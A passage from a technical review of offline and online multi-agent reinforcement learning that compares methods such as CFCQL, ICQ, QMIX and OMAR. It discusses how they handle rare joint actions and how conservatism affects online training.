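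On the random MPE data, CFCQL averaged 69.6 and ICQ 3.2, so the data supported much better behaviour than ICQ found. ICQ has trouble when good joint actions are rare. If 1% of the records from a state contain an action worth 10 and the rest are worth 0, ICQ's weighted average for that state is only 0.7 at α = 5. At α = 1 the average is almost 10, but the rare record then gets a weight of about 100, which raises its next-state value to nearly 1,000 and makes training very noisy.

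CFCQL can combine parts of different records, but it relies on QMIX to do this when actions are discrete. In the 3×3 payoff matrix, if the data never include (A, A), every record of A shows a payoff of −12, so a conservative learner will avoid A and has no evidence that it should do otherwise. *Learning from Good Trajectories in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines another difficulty, which arises when one agent plays well and another plays badly. The shared team reward does not show which agent played well, so giving a whole episode more weight can also teach agents to repeat the weaker agent's mistakes.

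### Conservatism in online training

Large teams also encounter joint actions missing from their data when they train online. *Revisiting Cooperative Off-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* measured how often the joint action used in a target was absent from the replay buffer. The share of such targets quickly fell to zero for a single agent, but with up to five agents the learner continued to depend on them.

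Pessimism nevertheless made online QMIX worse in the same study, which took minima over random subsets of an ensemble. On three SMACv2 maps with five agents a side, any degree of pessimism lowered the win rate. The proposed explanation is that QMIX can correct an inflated target because the target raises every agent's utility for its part of the joint action, so the team tries that action. Pessimism would discourage such trials. This correction can fail, however, as it did in online predator-prey, where QMIX's values exploded and DEMAR's ensemble minima did help.

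OMAR's search also helped much less when Pan, Huang and colleagues added it to MATD3 for online training on the Spread task. Teams can also train on recorded data first and then continue online. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, weighted imitation largely preserved its offline performance after the switch to online training, while policies that maximised the critic often improved but sometimes got worse. For single agents, Kim and Oh (2026) combined a conservative penalty with multi-step targets in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. This made the values less pessimistic and avoided the usual drop in performance when online training began.
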